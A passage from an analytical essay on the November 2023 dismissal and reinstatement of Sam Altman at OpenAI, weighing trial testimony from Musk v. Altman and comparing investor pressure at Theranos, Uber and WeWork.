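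Sutskever confirmed the talks at trial in May 2026 and said he had been "not excited" about merging with another company, according to a Reuters report carried by the radio station 97.9 WEVE. His testimony leaves no reasonable doubt that the talks took place, but who favoured the merger remains unknown. His account of his colleagues' views is weaker evidence, because he was describing other people's attitudes two years later and hedged several of his answers. Toner made her denial in a social media post, not in testimony, and had an obvious interest in making it.

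### Why the directors dismissed Altman

Toner has explained the decision in much the same way since 2024. In an interview covered by Fortune (2024), she said all four directors came to feel they could not believe what Altman told them. In recorded testimony that jurors watched in May 2026, she said there was no single cause but "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to the board's oversight. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) also reports that Sutskever confirmed writing a memo to the board about a "consistent pattern of lying". Another former director spoke of a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*), a phrase Musk's lawyer attributed to McCauley.

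One of Toner's examples was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which she said the board learned about on Twitter. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, which checks her claims one at a time, finds that Altman seemed to accept this one. He said OpenAI regarded the launch as a low-key research release and did not foresee what followed. The two sides appear to agree on these facts but disagree about whether he should have told the directors.

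Another example is more contentious. In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper that presented Anthropic's approach to safety more favorably than OpenAI's. She says Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. Sutskever did not confirm this in the part of his deposition about the paper. He said he had found the paper close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish and had at one point supported removing her. Altman could therefore have had an honest reason for wanting her to go, even if he lied to the other directors.

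Altman testified on May 12, 2026, that he "was not trying to deceive the Board" and felt bad about the "misunderstandings". Under cross-examination, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courtroom, he spoke of "a breakdown of trust" and "a big difference of opinion". Everyone involved seems to accept that trust had collapsed, but they disagree over whether Altman caused this by misleading the directors or the directors misjudged him. The answer depends largely on what he intended.

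Many outsiders at first assumed that the cause was AI safety. That week, Fortune (2023) reported one leading theory, that the board thought Altman was selling the technology before OpenAI had proper safeguards. There were also reports of a research breakthrough called Q*. But an internal company memo said the reason was a "breakdown in communications" between Altman and the board, not safety or security practices. Shear also denied that the cause was a disagreement over safety.

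Safety was still part of the directors' complaint. Toner has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had. Part of the directors' job was to stop anything dangerous, so they had a particular reason to care about candour. But there is little public evidence that they dismissed Altman because a new model looked dangerous. Sutskever recalled Toner telling executives, after the dismissal, that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. If he remembers correctly, the remark suggests how far she was prepared to go once the crisis had begun, but it does not explain her vote.

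### *Musk v. Altman* as a source

Sutskever had good reasons to go easy on OpenAI in his deposition. He still owned a stake in the company, worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. Yet he confirmed that he had accused Altman of lying and had thought dismissal was the right response, which makes this part of his testimony more believable. He told the court that he had signed the letter for Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed, so his signature does not show that he had changed his mind about Altman's honesty.

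But he admitted that some of what he wrote about Altman was secondhand and that he had not checked it with the people concerned. His deposition is therefore good evidence of what he believed when he voted, but much weaker evidence that he was right.

The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026, and The Verge (2026) listed the exhibits as they became public. Messages from the time have an advantage over testimony because nobody wrote them with a jury in mind. During the crisis, Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad." Her reply shows how she saw the situation at that moment, but it is little evidence of why the board had acted.

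The lawyers chose what the jury saw, and neither side was trying to write a history of the dismissal. Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose and enriched themselves. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that his lawyers nevertheless spent significant time on the events of 2023. Their purpose was to attack Altman's credibility, and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how they used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to do so.

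OpenAI's lawyers had the opposite interest. At the deposition, one of them asked Sutskever how often Toner and McCauley attended board meetings in person and about links between Toner's former employer and Anthropic's founders. She also got him to say that the board had been inexperienced and had rushed the process. Her questions also brought out the account of the merger talks. Each answer may be true, but together they make the directors look careless or biased, just as the passages chosen by Musk's side make Altman look dishonest.

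OpenAI's lawyers objected that Musk's lawyers had handed Sutskever exhibits with passages already highlighted. Musk's lawyers complained that they had never received a second memo, in which Sutskever criticised Brockman. Given these disputes over the documents, a message's absence from the exhibits does not show that nobody sent it.

Musk's written complaint deserves more caution than the testimony. In the copy published by HackerNoon, he alleges that Altman and Microsoft forced out most of the board and that Altman handpicked the replacements with Microsoft's approval. Musk had to prove these claims, and the jury never ruled on them.

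Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that no decisive document had emerged after two weeks of testimony. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, said that the case came down to whom the jurors believed. On May 18, 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The Decoder (2026) confirmed from the verdict form that they had answered only the questions about the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for suing. They therefore did not have to say whom they believed. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims.

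Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, but he is unlikely to win. The judge said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Elon Musk Loses Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, and appeals courts are reluctant to disturb findings of fact. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, thought such a ruling could be appealed only in very rare circumstances. Even if Musk won, the reopened case would be about OpenAI's duties as a charity. A new trial might bring out more messages from November 2023, but no court would have to decide whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman.

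## How control of information weakens a board before and after it acts

OpenAI's board needed only four signatures to dismiss Altman, but most of what the directors knew about the company came from him or from people who worked for him. They tried to protect the other sources they found, so they could not tell many people why they had dismissed him.

### What the directors were told

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, three of its nine directors (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) ran the company, so the complaint that "the board" learned of the launch from Twitter comes from the outside directors. Toner and McCauley both testified that they had no advance notice and saw screenshots on social media, according to GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 court documents. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* gives a slightly different account,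 in which Toner first heard of the release when an employee asked another director whether the board knew. Both accounts could be true, and Altman did not tell her about the launch in either one.

Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, told the court that the "entire board" had been extremely concerned. She is not a neutral source, because Musk's lawyers called her as a witness and she has children with him. But Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the courtroom that she had also sent Altman a kind message after his dismissal.

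Altman described ChatGPT as a research release and said that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, though he conceded that he had probably not emailed the directors about this launch. His defence leaves the chief executive to decide which releases the directors need to hear about. Toner said she was not surprised, and concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board" oversee him. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts this lack of motivation in a very capable executive who disagrees even mildly with the board.

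The complaints about safety reviews are more serious because, in one case, Altman allegedly told the directors something untrue. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises reporting by Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* journalist and author of the 2025 Altman biography *The Optimist*. In winter 2022 Altman told the board that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4, the company's next model. Toner asked for the paperwork and learned that the committee had approved only one. An employee told McCauley that Microsoft had tried out the model in India without the committee's approval, which Altman had not mentioned. The directors were also surprised to find that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he did not benefit from it.

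The directors found out about the committee's approvals because Toner was persistent. They learned about the test in India because an employee happened to speak up, and they could not have asked for documents about a test they had never heard of. OpenAI's board also could not simply demand proof that a model was safe. Toner told the jury that building AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test for safety. The directors could at most check whether the committee had done its review, and they had received a wrong answer about that.

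Senior staff could have given the board the information it lacked. Murati wrote Altman a list of complaints about his management in September 2022. According to *OpenAI #12*, thezvi's blog post on Hagey's findings, Altman responded by bringing the head of human resources to their private meetings until Murati said she would not take her feedback to the board. Thezvi believes Altman deserved to be fired, and others might describe those meetings differently. Murati did eventually talk to the directors.

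### The 52-page memo

In autumn 2023 Sutskever began discussing Altman with the three outside directors. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether Sutskever had screenshots, and Sutskever compiled a 52-page memo. He said in his deposition that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He sent the memo only to the outside directors, in a self-deleting email, because he feared it would leak. If Altman had learned of the discussions, Sutskever said, "he would just find a way to make them disappear."

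The directors were suspicious of Sutskever too. Futurism's *Trial by Fire*, an article on Hagey's book, reports that they told him they had worried he might be a spy testing their loyalty. They had so few independent sources that they could not easily tell whether he was genuine.

The need for secrecy also made the memo less reliable. In it, Sutskever suggested people the directors could talk to, but he recalled no discussion of doing so. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the witnesses himself, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He also wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Altman denies that Y Combinator fired him.

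Another item had better support. The memo accused Altman of telling Murati that OpenAI's lawyers thought a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need the safety committee's approval. When Murati checked with Jason Kwon, the executive Altman had cited, Kwon replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". Yet Sutskever testified that he did not know whether the model had gone through the committee, or whether Altman had wanted it to. So the memo combined messages written at the time with third-hand stories, and the directors had no quick way to tell them apart. Sutskever later said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

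Interviewing more people would have strengthened the board's case but made a leak more likely. If each person the directors approached had a 10% chance of alerting Altman, the chance of keeping the investigation secret from him would be 73% after three conversations (0.9³) and 35% after ten (0.9¹⁰). A board that investigates its chief executive in secret will therefore tend to rely on a few witnesses, and OpenAI's board relied heavily on Murati.

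Sutskever had waited at least a year for a board that might vote Altman out, but he had not used the time to plan. Once the directors had a majority, they moved fast, and he later blamed the rush on the board's inexperience "in board matters". They probably also rushed because two new directors friendly to Altman would have ended the majority. Sutskever had not expected OpenAI's employees to "feel strongly either way", and he might have learned otherwise by talking to more of them.

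### Murati and Microsoft hear the news

The four directors signed the dismissal on Thursday, November 16, and told Murati that evening that she would be interim chief executive. On Friday she phoned Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. Scott wrote to colleagues that she had sounded "like she had been run over by a truck".

The directors were counting on Murati to calm the staff while they looked for a permanent replacement. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) gives Toner's account of what went wrong. Murati did not want the job unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, while Toner thought that Murati's own support would do much to make it legitimate. Toner said Murati was checking the wind and "didn't realize that she was the wind". She also called Murati "remarkably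 passive" and said she seemed uninterested in telling her team that her complaints had helped cause the dismissal.

Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to stay on as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller explanation, according to Bensinger and Babu (2026). She described her concerns as "completely management related" and said the board had not followed a process that people could trust. Her complaints are compatible with wanting Altman to stay, since someone who complains about her boss may only want him to behave better. The directors seem to have taken her evidence as a promise of support.

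OpenAI's directors were also slow to explain themselves to Murati. In thezvi's reading of Hagey, they did not give her their reasons even when they asked her to take over. Early on Monday she texted Altman that they had "walked me through all the reasons", but by then she had been trying to rehire him and they were replacing her with Shear. Allegro's board avoided this problem because Klaassen's interim successor was one of the directors who had voted him out.

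### The legal case for saying little

The board kept its announcement brief on its lawyers' advice. Companies often dismiss executives in vague language, partly for fear of defamation claims. A director who publicly calls a chief executive a liar is making a factual claim that could damage the executive's career. If the executive sues, truth is a defence, but a long series of small deceptions is expensive to prove, particularly when some of the evidence is secondhand. Directors must also keep the company's confidences, and if they describe their lawyers' advice in public, they can lose the right to keep that advice out of court. No one had a clear legal right to an explanation, either. Even a listed American company, which must report a chief executive's departure within four business days, does not have to say why it happened.

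OpenAI's directors also stayed silent to protect Murati. Hagey reports that they felt unable to reveal that some of their most detailed evidence had come from her. Explaining the dismissal would have exposed the new chief executive as a source of the case against her predecessor.

These reasons justify a cautious press release better than they justify saying little in private. American defamation law generally gives some protection to statements made in good faith to people with a legitimate interest in the subject, and OpenAI's largest investor could plausibly claim such an interest. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from directors about the specifics of their decision and thought there might have been "jealousies". He also thought a director should have contacted him before the firing. He called OpenAI's handling of it "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft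 CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Nadella was on Altman's side and had no reason to be generous to the directors, but he was the outsider whose patience they most needed, and they gave him little to weigh against Altman's version.

On Sunday the board issued a second statement, saying that Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined its ability to supervise the company. Murati texted Nadella that she was not putting her name on it. The board had now made the accusation twice without giving an example. Toner's first public explanation, that the aim had been "to strengthen OpenAI", appeared in the *Wall Street Journal* on December 7, about two weeks after Altman's return (Fortune, 2023).

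### How Altman's supporters made his case

Altman ran what he later called a "sort of government-in-exile" from his house in San Francisco. Veteran start-up investor Ron Conway, Airbnb co-founder Brian Chesky and crisis communications specialist Chris Lehane joined by phone and video, sometimes for hours a day. Their influence was almost entirely informal because none of them had any authority at OpenAI, though Lehane later went to work there.

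On the night of the dismissal, Conway publicly called it a coup and compared it to Apple's removal of Steve Jobs in 1985, in a post that Fortune (2023) covered the next day. He texted Chesky and Lehane to demand a publicity campaign, writing "This is REPUTATIONAL TO SAM". Lehane urged Altman to fight hard on social media, and Chesky passed criticism of the board to the technology journalist Kara Swisher. When Altman and Nadella worked on a statement together, Altman suggested saying that their priority was "to save openai", and Nadella proposed calmer wording about ensuring that it "continues to thrive".

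Meanwhile, other people were offering their own explanations for the board's decision. Reid Hoffman, a former OpenAI director who also sat on Microsoft's board, phoned around looking for embezzlement or sexual harassment and found neither. He told Nadella the cause might be "effective-altruism craziness". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good possible, and many of its members worry about dangerous AI. Lehane has maintained that effective altruists on the board carried out a coup. Scott's theory was more personal. He emailed Microsoft colleagues on Sunday morning that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss" (Internal Tech Emails, 2026, *The fate of civilization is at stake*). Both explanations, a plot by safety campaigners and a quarrel between colleagues, turn attention away from whether Altman had misled the directors.

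thezvi argues that Altman's allies deliberately spread a false story about safety and effective altruism. They certainly promoted it, but they may not have needed to, because OpenAI's nonprofit mission suggested a dispute over safety to anyone looking for an explanation. Hagey's biography and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* gave readers a much fuller account of Sutskever's and Murati's complaints about Altman's conduct. Both came out in 2025, when the board that might have used them was long gone.

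According to one unnamed person with knowledge of the conversation, Altman told Murati during the crisis that people on his side were "going all out" and were "finding bad things" with which to discredit her and others who had acted against him. Altman does not recall this. If this account is true, the intimidation would help explain her reluctance to defend the board.

The directors might still have lost if they had published their evidence. Murati had supplied much of it, yet her name was the first on the employees' letter demanding that the board resign. Sutskever, who had written the memo, signed as well. Other employees might have reacted differently to the details, but the two people inside the company who knew the case best did not think it was worth losing the company over.

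### Theranos, where the board heard the warning and did not act

Theranos, a start-up that Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, claimed to run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. Its board had far more famous members than OpenAI's but did much less. The fullest account is *Bad Blood* (2018), by John Carreyrou, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who exposed the company.

George Shultz, a former US Secretary of State, met Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of Theranos, in 2011 and joined the company's board that summer. He introduced her to friends from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University where he was a fellow. The board soon included Henry Kissinger, another former Secretary of State; William Perry, a former Secretary of Defense; and Sam Nunn, a former senator. Two later members, the surgeon and former senator Bill Frist and the epidemiologist William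 Foege, had medical training, but neither specialised in laboratory testing. The directors' names reassured investors and partners, who could easily assume that such people had checked the technology, but the directors depended on Holmes to tell them whether it worked.

Shultz then received inside information that most directors never get. His grandson Tyler worked at Theranos and saw its machines give inconsistent results. When he checked the syphilis test, the machines caught only 65% of known positive samples in one run and 80% in another, although the company claimed 95%. Tyler emailed his concerns to Holmes in April 2014. Her deputy, Sunny Balwani, replied with insults, and Tyler resigned. Holmes phoned his grandfather the same day to complain about him. George Shultz heard Tyler out but told him he believed the company. A year later, Theranos suspected Tyler of talking to Carreyrou.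 When Tyler went to his grandfather's house to discuss it, he found two of the company's lawyers waiting upstairs with legal papers. His parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal costs.

George Shultz, a Theranos director, could not judge a syphilis test himself, so he had to choose between believing his grandson Tyler, who had worked at the company for less than a year, and believing its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, whom he admired. He could have asked an outside laboratory to settle the question, but acting on the answer would have been harder. From late 2013 Holmes had more than 99% of the shareholder votes and could have replaced any director who opposed her. Shultz later said he was proud of Tyler, and in January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

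### Would earlier consultation have helped?

Theranos is also the best argument for OpenAI's secrecy. In 2008, before Shultz arrived, two executives warned a director that Holmes had exaggerated the company's revenue prospects. The board decided to replace her as chief executive and called her in to tell her. Over about two hours she talked the directors out of it, and within weeks she had fired both executives. Sutskever's fear that Altman would make the discussions "disappear" was therefore reasonable, especially if Toner is right that Altman had already lied to other directors to remove her.

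Telling Microsoft before the vote would probably have been a mistake. Nadella worked closely with Altman and had billions of dollars at stake, so he would have had good reason to warn Altman or ask the board for a delay. This reason for secrecy no longer applied once the directors had signed. By Friday afternoon Altman already knew he was out, and a frank call to Nadella, with three or four documented examples, could not have changed the vote. The call might not have won Nadella over, but it would have made "jealousies" a harder explanation to believe.

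Murati already knew most of the allegations, so the directors had less to hide from her than from anyone else. Before signing anything, they could have asked her whether she would defend the dismissal to the staff and let the directors say where the evidence came from. She might have warned Altman, which could have ended the attempt. More probably, judging by her testimony, she would have told them that she wanted him to stay. They would then have known, while Altman was still unaware of the plan, that they needed another interim chief executive or more time.

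## How investors and business partners apply pressure

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and its only supplier of computing power, although its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had no vote at OpenAI and no right to an explanation of Altman's dismissal. By Sunday night, Microsoft was also offering jobs to the people who had left. A board can dismiss a chief executive by vote, but the company still needs money, computing power and staff, and anyone who controls one of these can make the board's decision hard to sustain.

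Suppose a board believes that removing its chief executive would benefit the company's mission by 30 units, and that losing most of the staff would harm it by 100. If the directors see a 10% chance of a walkout, the expected harm is 10, so the dismissal looks worthwhile. Then an outside company offers everyone a job, and the directors raise their estimate to 60%. The expected harm is now 60, so they do better to take the chief executive back, even though their opinion of him hasn't changed. An investor who delays a payment, or a supplier who rations computing power, can change the board's calculation in the same way. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the outsider has raised c, the cost of overruling the agent.

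### What Microsoft could do under its contracts

Quartz (2026) lists three Microsoft investments in OpenAI, of $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. A study of such partnerships by the FTC, the US competition and consumer protection regulator, notes that Microsoft's accounts describe "total funding commitments of $13 billion". During the crisis, the news site Semafor reported that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the promised $10 billion, and that much of the total would come as credit for using Microsoft's computers. Microsoft's accounts for September 2025, almost two years later, still showed $1.4 billion of the $13 billion unpaid.

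The prospect of the next payment had influenced OpenAI before. Murati testified that in 2022 Altman told her the company had to reach $100 million in revenue to keep Microsoft's investments coming. GeekWire reported that OpenAI expanded its sales effort in response. Murati's account of what Microsoft wanted is secondhand, but it shows how an investor can change a company's priorities without a board vote.

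Computing power gave Microsoft a stronger hold over OpenAI, which had agreed to use no other supplier. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated the relationship after Altman's return, and its *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) concludes that control of computing power let Microsoft put significant pressure on OpenAI. OpenAI had first told the CMA that Microsoft could not materially influence it. In September 2024 it instead described Microsoft's position in five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used that position. By then OpenAI had a reason to complain, because it wanted a restructuring that needed Microsoft's consent, but Microsoft itself accepted that it had been able to influence OpenAI materially since 2019.

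Emerson's point about mutual dependence applies here, because cutting off OpenAI's access to computers would have hurt Microsoft's own business. Microsoft had built its Copilot products on OpenAI's models and diverted scarce computers from its own researchers. Nadella testified that Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", according to GeekWire's report from the trial. Microsoft did not publicly threaten to cut OpenAI off. On the day of the dismissal, Microsoft (2023) said it remained committed to the partnership and "to Mira and the team", and on Sunday it said it looked forward to working with Emmett Shear.

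Microsoft also had approval rights over what its agreement with OpenAI called "Major Decisions". According to an internal OpenAI memo of June 2019, these included changes to the company's structure, payments to the partners, and any merger or dissolution. They needed the consent of limited partners (the outside investors) who had together supplied most of the limited partners' money. Microsoft's $1 billion made up 85% of that money, so it could give or withhold this consent alone.

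Microsoft's listed approval rights cover mergers but not the dismissal of a chief executive. The Competition and Markets Authority describes Microsoft's voting rights under the 2023 agreement as typical protections for a financial investor. The approval right over changes of structure was still in force in 2025. If the right over mergers had also remained in force, Microsoft could have blocked the deal with Anthropic that the directors discussed that weekend, which was one of their few alternatives to taking Altman back.

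*How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019) reports Greg Brockman as saying that Microsoft was entitled to a director on the nonprofit's board but had not appointed one. Microsoft never used the right, and the 2023 agreements dropped it. A seat might have made only a limited difference. The four directors who dismissed Altman would still have been a majority of seven, and could still have acted without telling the rest of the board. But they would have had to hide their plan from one more colleague, who could have demanded answers afterwards as a fellow director.

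Microsoft could also hardly make an investor's strongest complaint, that the directors had wronged it by putting OpenAI's mission ahead of its money. When OpenAI set up its capped-profit company in 2019, it announced that every investor and employee had to agree that the mission came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". The notice appeared in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork.

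Microsoft's contract with OpenAI gave it decisive leverage only later, in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation. The change required Microsoft's approval, although Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that his company had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI. A financing led by the Japanese technology investor SoftBank also depended on completing the change by the end of the year. In the final deal, Microsoft received about 27% of the new company and a commitment from OpenAI to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud services, and gave up its right of first refusal over new computing contracts. OpenAI (2025) said in its announcement of the deal that Microsoft supported the board's plan.

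### A subsidiary prepared over a weekend

In November 2023 Microsoft relied mainly on a plan for a new subsidiary, which was outside its contracts with OpenAI. At 7:42 on Saturday morning, less than a day after Altman's dismissal, Nadella texted him that he had "one idea". That evening Nadella forwarded a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, about the subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (RAI stood for Responsible Artificial Intelligence). The lawyers had finished the paperwork and could file it as soon as the Washington state office opened on Monday. Smith wrote that Microsoft could then provide the money and "support Sam in whatever way is needed".

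Shortly before midnight on Sunday, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft with some of their colleagues. On Monday he told Bloomberg that anyone else at OpenAI who wanted to leave would be welcome, as Confino (2023) reported in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*. On Tuesday Kevin Scott publicly promised matching pay. By then nearly all of OpenAI's employees had signed the letter threatening to leave.

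Microsoft estimated that absorbing the OpenAI team would cost about $25 billion, which Nadella confirmed in his deposition. The money would have matched employees' pay and replaced the OpenAI shares they had not yet earned. It comes to roughly $32 million for each of the 770 employees and is nearly twice what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI. Few companies could have made such an offer believable in two days. Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* attributes the estimate to one of the co-founders rather than Microsoft, but GeekWire is the better source because it worked from the court documents.

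Microsoft's job offers gave OpenAI's staff an alternative to staying. They were informal influence, because Microsoft made them without using any right it held over OpenAI. But a contract made the offers more attractive, because Microsoft's licence let it use most of OpenAI's technology and researchers who moved would not have had to start again with nothing. Nadella had told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". According to Courthouse News, he explained at trial that he meant the technology, and that Microsoft would still have had a stake in it if OpenAI had collapsed.

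Helen Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission, according to Luciano-Adams (2026) in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. She said it made the employees' threat to leave much more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. Her testimony is valuable because she was one of the people under pressure, but it also gives her a respectable reason for having backed down, so she had some interest in stressing it. Sutskever's explanation that he was trying to save the company supports her account, though. He called his reversal "a Hail Mary" (Piedmont Exedra, 2026).

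Nadella described the plan as a way to limit the damage. He said in his deposition that "in a world of bad choices" hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing", and that the worst outcome would have been for everyone to join Microsoft's competitors. At trial he added that he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a rival. Microsoft's financial interests make this account believable. Smith had told the company's directors in January 2023 that its $13 billion could return $92 billion. Microsoft could expect that return only if OpenAI survived, and paying another $25 billion to rebuild the team elsewhere was a poor substitute.

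Nadella also told the jury that he had wanted to help the board "get control of their own employees". That is harder to accept, because if he had mainly wanted the staff to stay under the directors who had dismissed Altman, he could have backed Shear without offering anyone a job, although he would then have risked losing the researchers to Google. The offer kept the staff away from Microsoft's competitors, but it also made it easier for them to defy the board, which put pressure on the directors whether or not Nadella wanted it to.

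Nadella's lawyers also disputed the charge that Microsoft had captured OpenAI. Microsoft's licence was exclusive, but Nadella testified that OpenAI had kept the right to commercialise its own technology. The licence also excluded artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things humans can. So even if the whole team had gone to Microsoft, the nonprofit would still have controlled valuable models, but it would have had almost nobody to improve them and would have had to run them on Microsoft's computers.

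The Competition and Markets Authority examined internal documents from Microsoft and OpenAI and called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of these events. It found that after Altman's dismissal, Microsoft dealt mostly with him and OpenAI's other executives. One Microsoft executive had very few direct contacts with one director. This suggests Nadella was more Altman's ally than the mediator described in press reports. The regulator thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but it gave much of the credit to him, his fellow executives and the staff.

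That judgement is persuasive on who started and organised the campaign, but it does not measure how much Microsoft mattered. The regulator was asking whether Microsoft had gone from influencing OpenAI's commercial policy to controlling it in the legal sense, and a company can change the outcome of one crisis without acquiring that control. Microsoft's plan for OpenAI was probably more than a bluff. In March 2024 it did something similar on a smaller scale, hiring much of the staff of Inflection, another AI start-up, and licensing its technology.

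### Thrive and the employees' money

Thrive Capital's tender offer affected the staff more directly. Thrive was leading investors who planned to buy up to $1 billion of OpenAI stock, possibly more, from employees and other holders at the $86 billion valuation. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so a tender offer may be an employee's first chance in years to turn them into cash. Divided equally among OpenAI's 770 employees, $1 billion would have come to about $1.3 million each, though holdings varied widely and former employees could sell too.

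The buyers had not yet completed the share purchase when the board dismissed Altman. The Information, a technology news site, reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that three former employees who had planned to sell no longer expected the deal to happen, or expected a lower price. By Saturday night the sale looked safe again, because the staff were working to bring Altman back. The sale could influence employees without anyone threatening them. If someone hoping to sell $1 million of shares thought the sale had a 90% chance with Altman and a 30% chance without him, his return would raise that person's expected proceeds by $600,000.

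After Altman's reinstatement, The Information reported that Thrive's deal was back on track. OpenAI completed it in February 2024 at the original valuation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024). The deal gave employees a strong financial reason to want Altman back and to save OpenAI, but this does not show that money was their main reason. Microsoft's promise made it less risky for them to threaten to leave, because they would lose less if they failed to save the company.

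### Uber in 2017

Investors used similar pressure to remove Travis Kalanick, the co-founder and chief executive of the ride-hailing company Uber. Kalanick had much better formal protection than Altman. According to press reports, he and his allies held a majority of the shareholder votes, largely through supervoting shares. The venture capital firm Benchmark, one of Uber's largest investors, later put Kalanick's own share at about 16% of the votes and 10% of the stock in a court complaint.

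On June 20, 2017, two Benchmark partners gave Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, a letter at a hotel in Chicago. In it, Benchmark and four other investors (First Round Capital, Lowercase Capital, Menlo Ventures and Fidelity) demanded that he resign immediately. According to Mike Isaac of the *New York Times*, the five held more than a quarter of the stock and about 40% of the votes, which was not enough to replace the board. Kalanick argued for hours and then resigned.

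Kalanick could have refused the investors' demand. *Super Pumped* (Isaac, 2019) describes how they planned to make it public if he did. That year, a former engineer, Susan Fowler, had already written about sexual harassment at Uber, a Google sister company had sued over trade secrets, and Kalanick was on leave after an outside investigation of the company's culture. A public revolt by his main backers would have made it harder for Uber to hire managers, raise money or sell shares to the public. It would also have reduced the value of his own stake, which was worth billions.

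Kalanick resigned within a day of the letter, but he kept formal power through his board seat and special voting rights. In September he appointed two directors, Ursula Burns and John Thain, without consulting his colleagues. Benchmark had already sued him over his right to fill those seats. The dispute ended with a deal in which a group led by SoftBank bought about 17.5% of Uber. When the deal closed in January 2018, Uber gave every share one vote, which ended Kalanick's special voting power, and Benchmark dropped its case. Kalanick sold almost a third of his holding for about $1.4 billion.

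### WeWork in 2019

In August 2019, the office rental company WeWork published a prospectus for its planned share offering. The prospectus reported that Adam Neumann controlled a majority of the votes, through shares that carried 20 votes each, and that the company had lost $1.9 billion in 2018, slightly more than its revenue. SoftBank had valued WeWork at $47 billion in January, but investors considering the new offering thought it was worth far less, and many disliked Neumann's power and his private dealings with the company.

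WeWork needed the offering to succeed because its banks had agreed to lend it $6 billion only if it raised at least $3 billion from selling shares. When investors balked, it lost access to all $9 billion. Neumann had lawful control of the company but could not make anyone buy its shares, so he gave up some of that control, first halving his votes to ten a share. The company postponed the offering in mid-September, and on September 24 he stepped down as chief executive and agreed to keep only three votes a share.

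By October WeWork was weeks from running out of cash. SoftBank, which had already invested or promised about $10 billion, offered $5 billion in loans, brought forward a $1.5 billion payment it already owed and proposed to buy up to $3 billion of shares from existing holders. The rescue valued WeWork at about $8 billion. In return for leaving the board, Neumann could sell up to $970 million of his shares, receive a $185 million consulting fee and borrow about $500 million to repay his bank loans. The total was more than $1.6 billion, including the $500 million loan, which he would have to repay.

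SoftBank paid so much because each side could badly hurt the other. Bankruptcy would have wiped out most of the value of Neumann's WeWork shares and of SoftBank's much larger investment, and Neumann still had enough formal power to obstruct the rescue. His votes were more useful for bargaining than for running the company. SoftBank later withdrew its offer to buy the $3 billion of shares. Neumann and a committee of WeWork directors sued, and in 2021 SoftBank settled by buying about half as many.

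SoftBank financed both Uber and WeWork, and Benchmark had partners on both boards. The investors' stakes are enough to explain why each wanted the chief executive out, so this overlap need not indicate an elite network. Personal ties are more likely to explain how quickly investors and business partners acted. Five investors could agree on a letter about Kalanick, and Nadella could text Altman on a Saturday morning, because they already knew whom to contact.

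### Does the need for capital predict who prevails?

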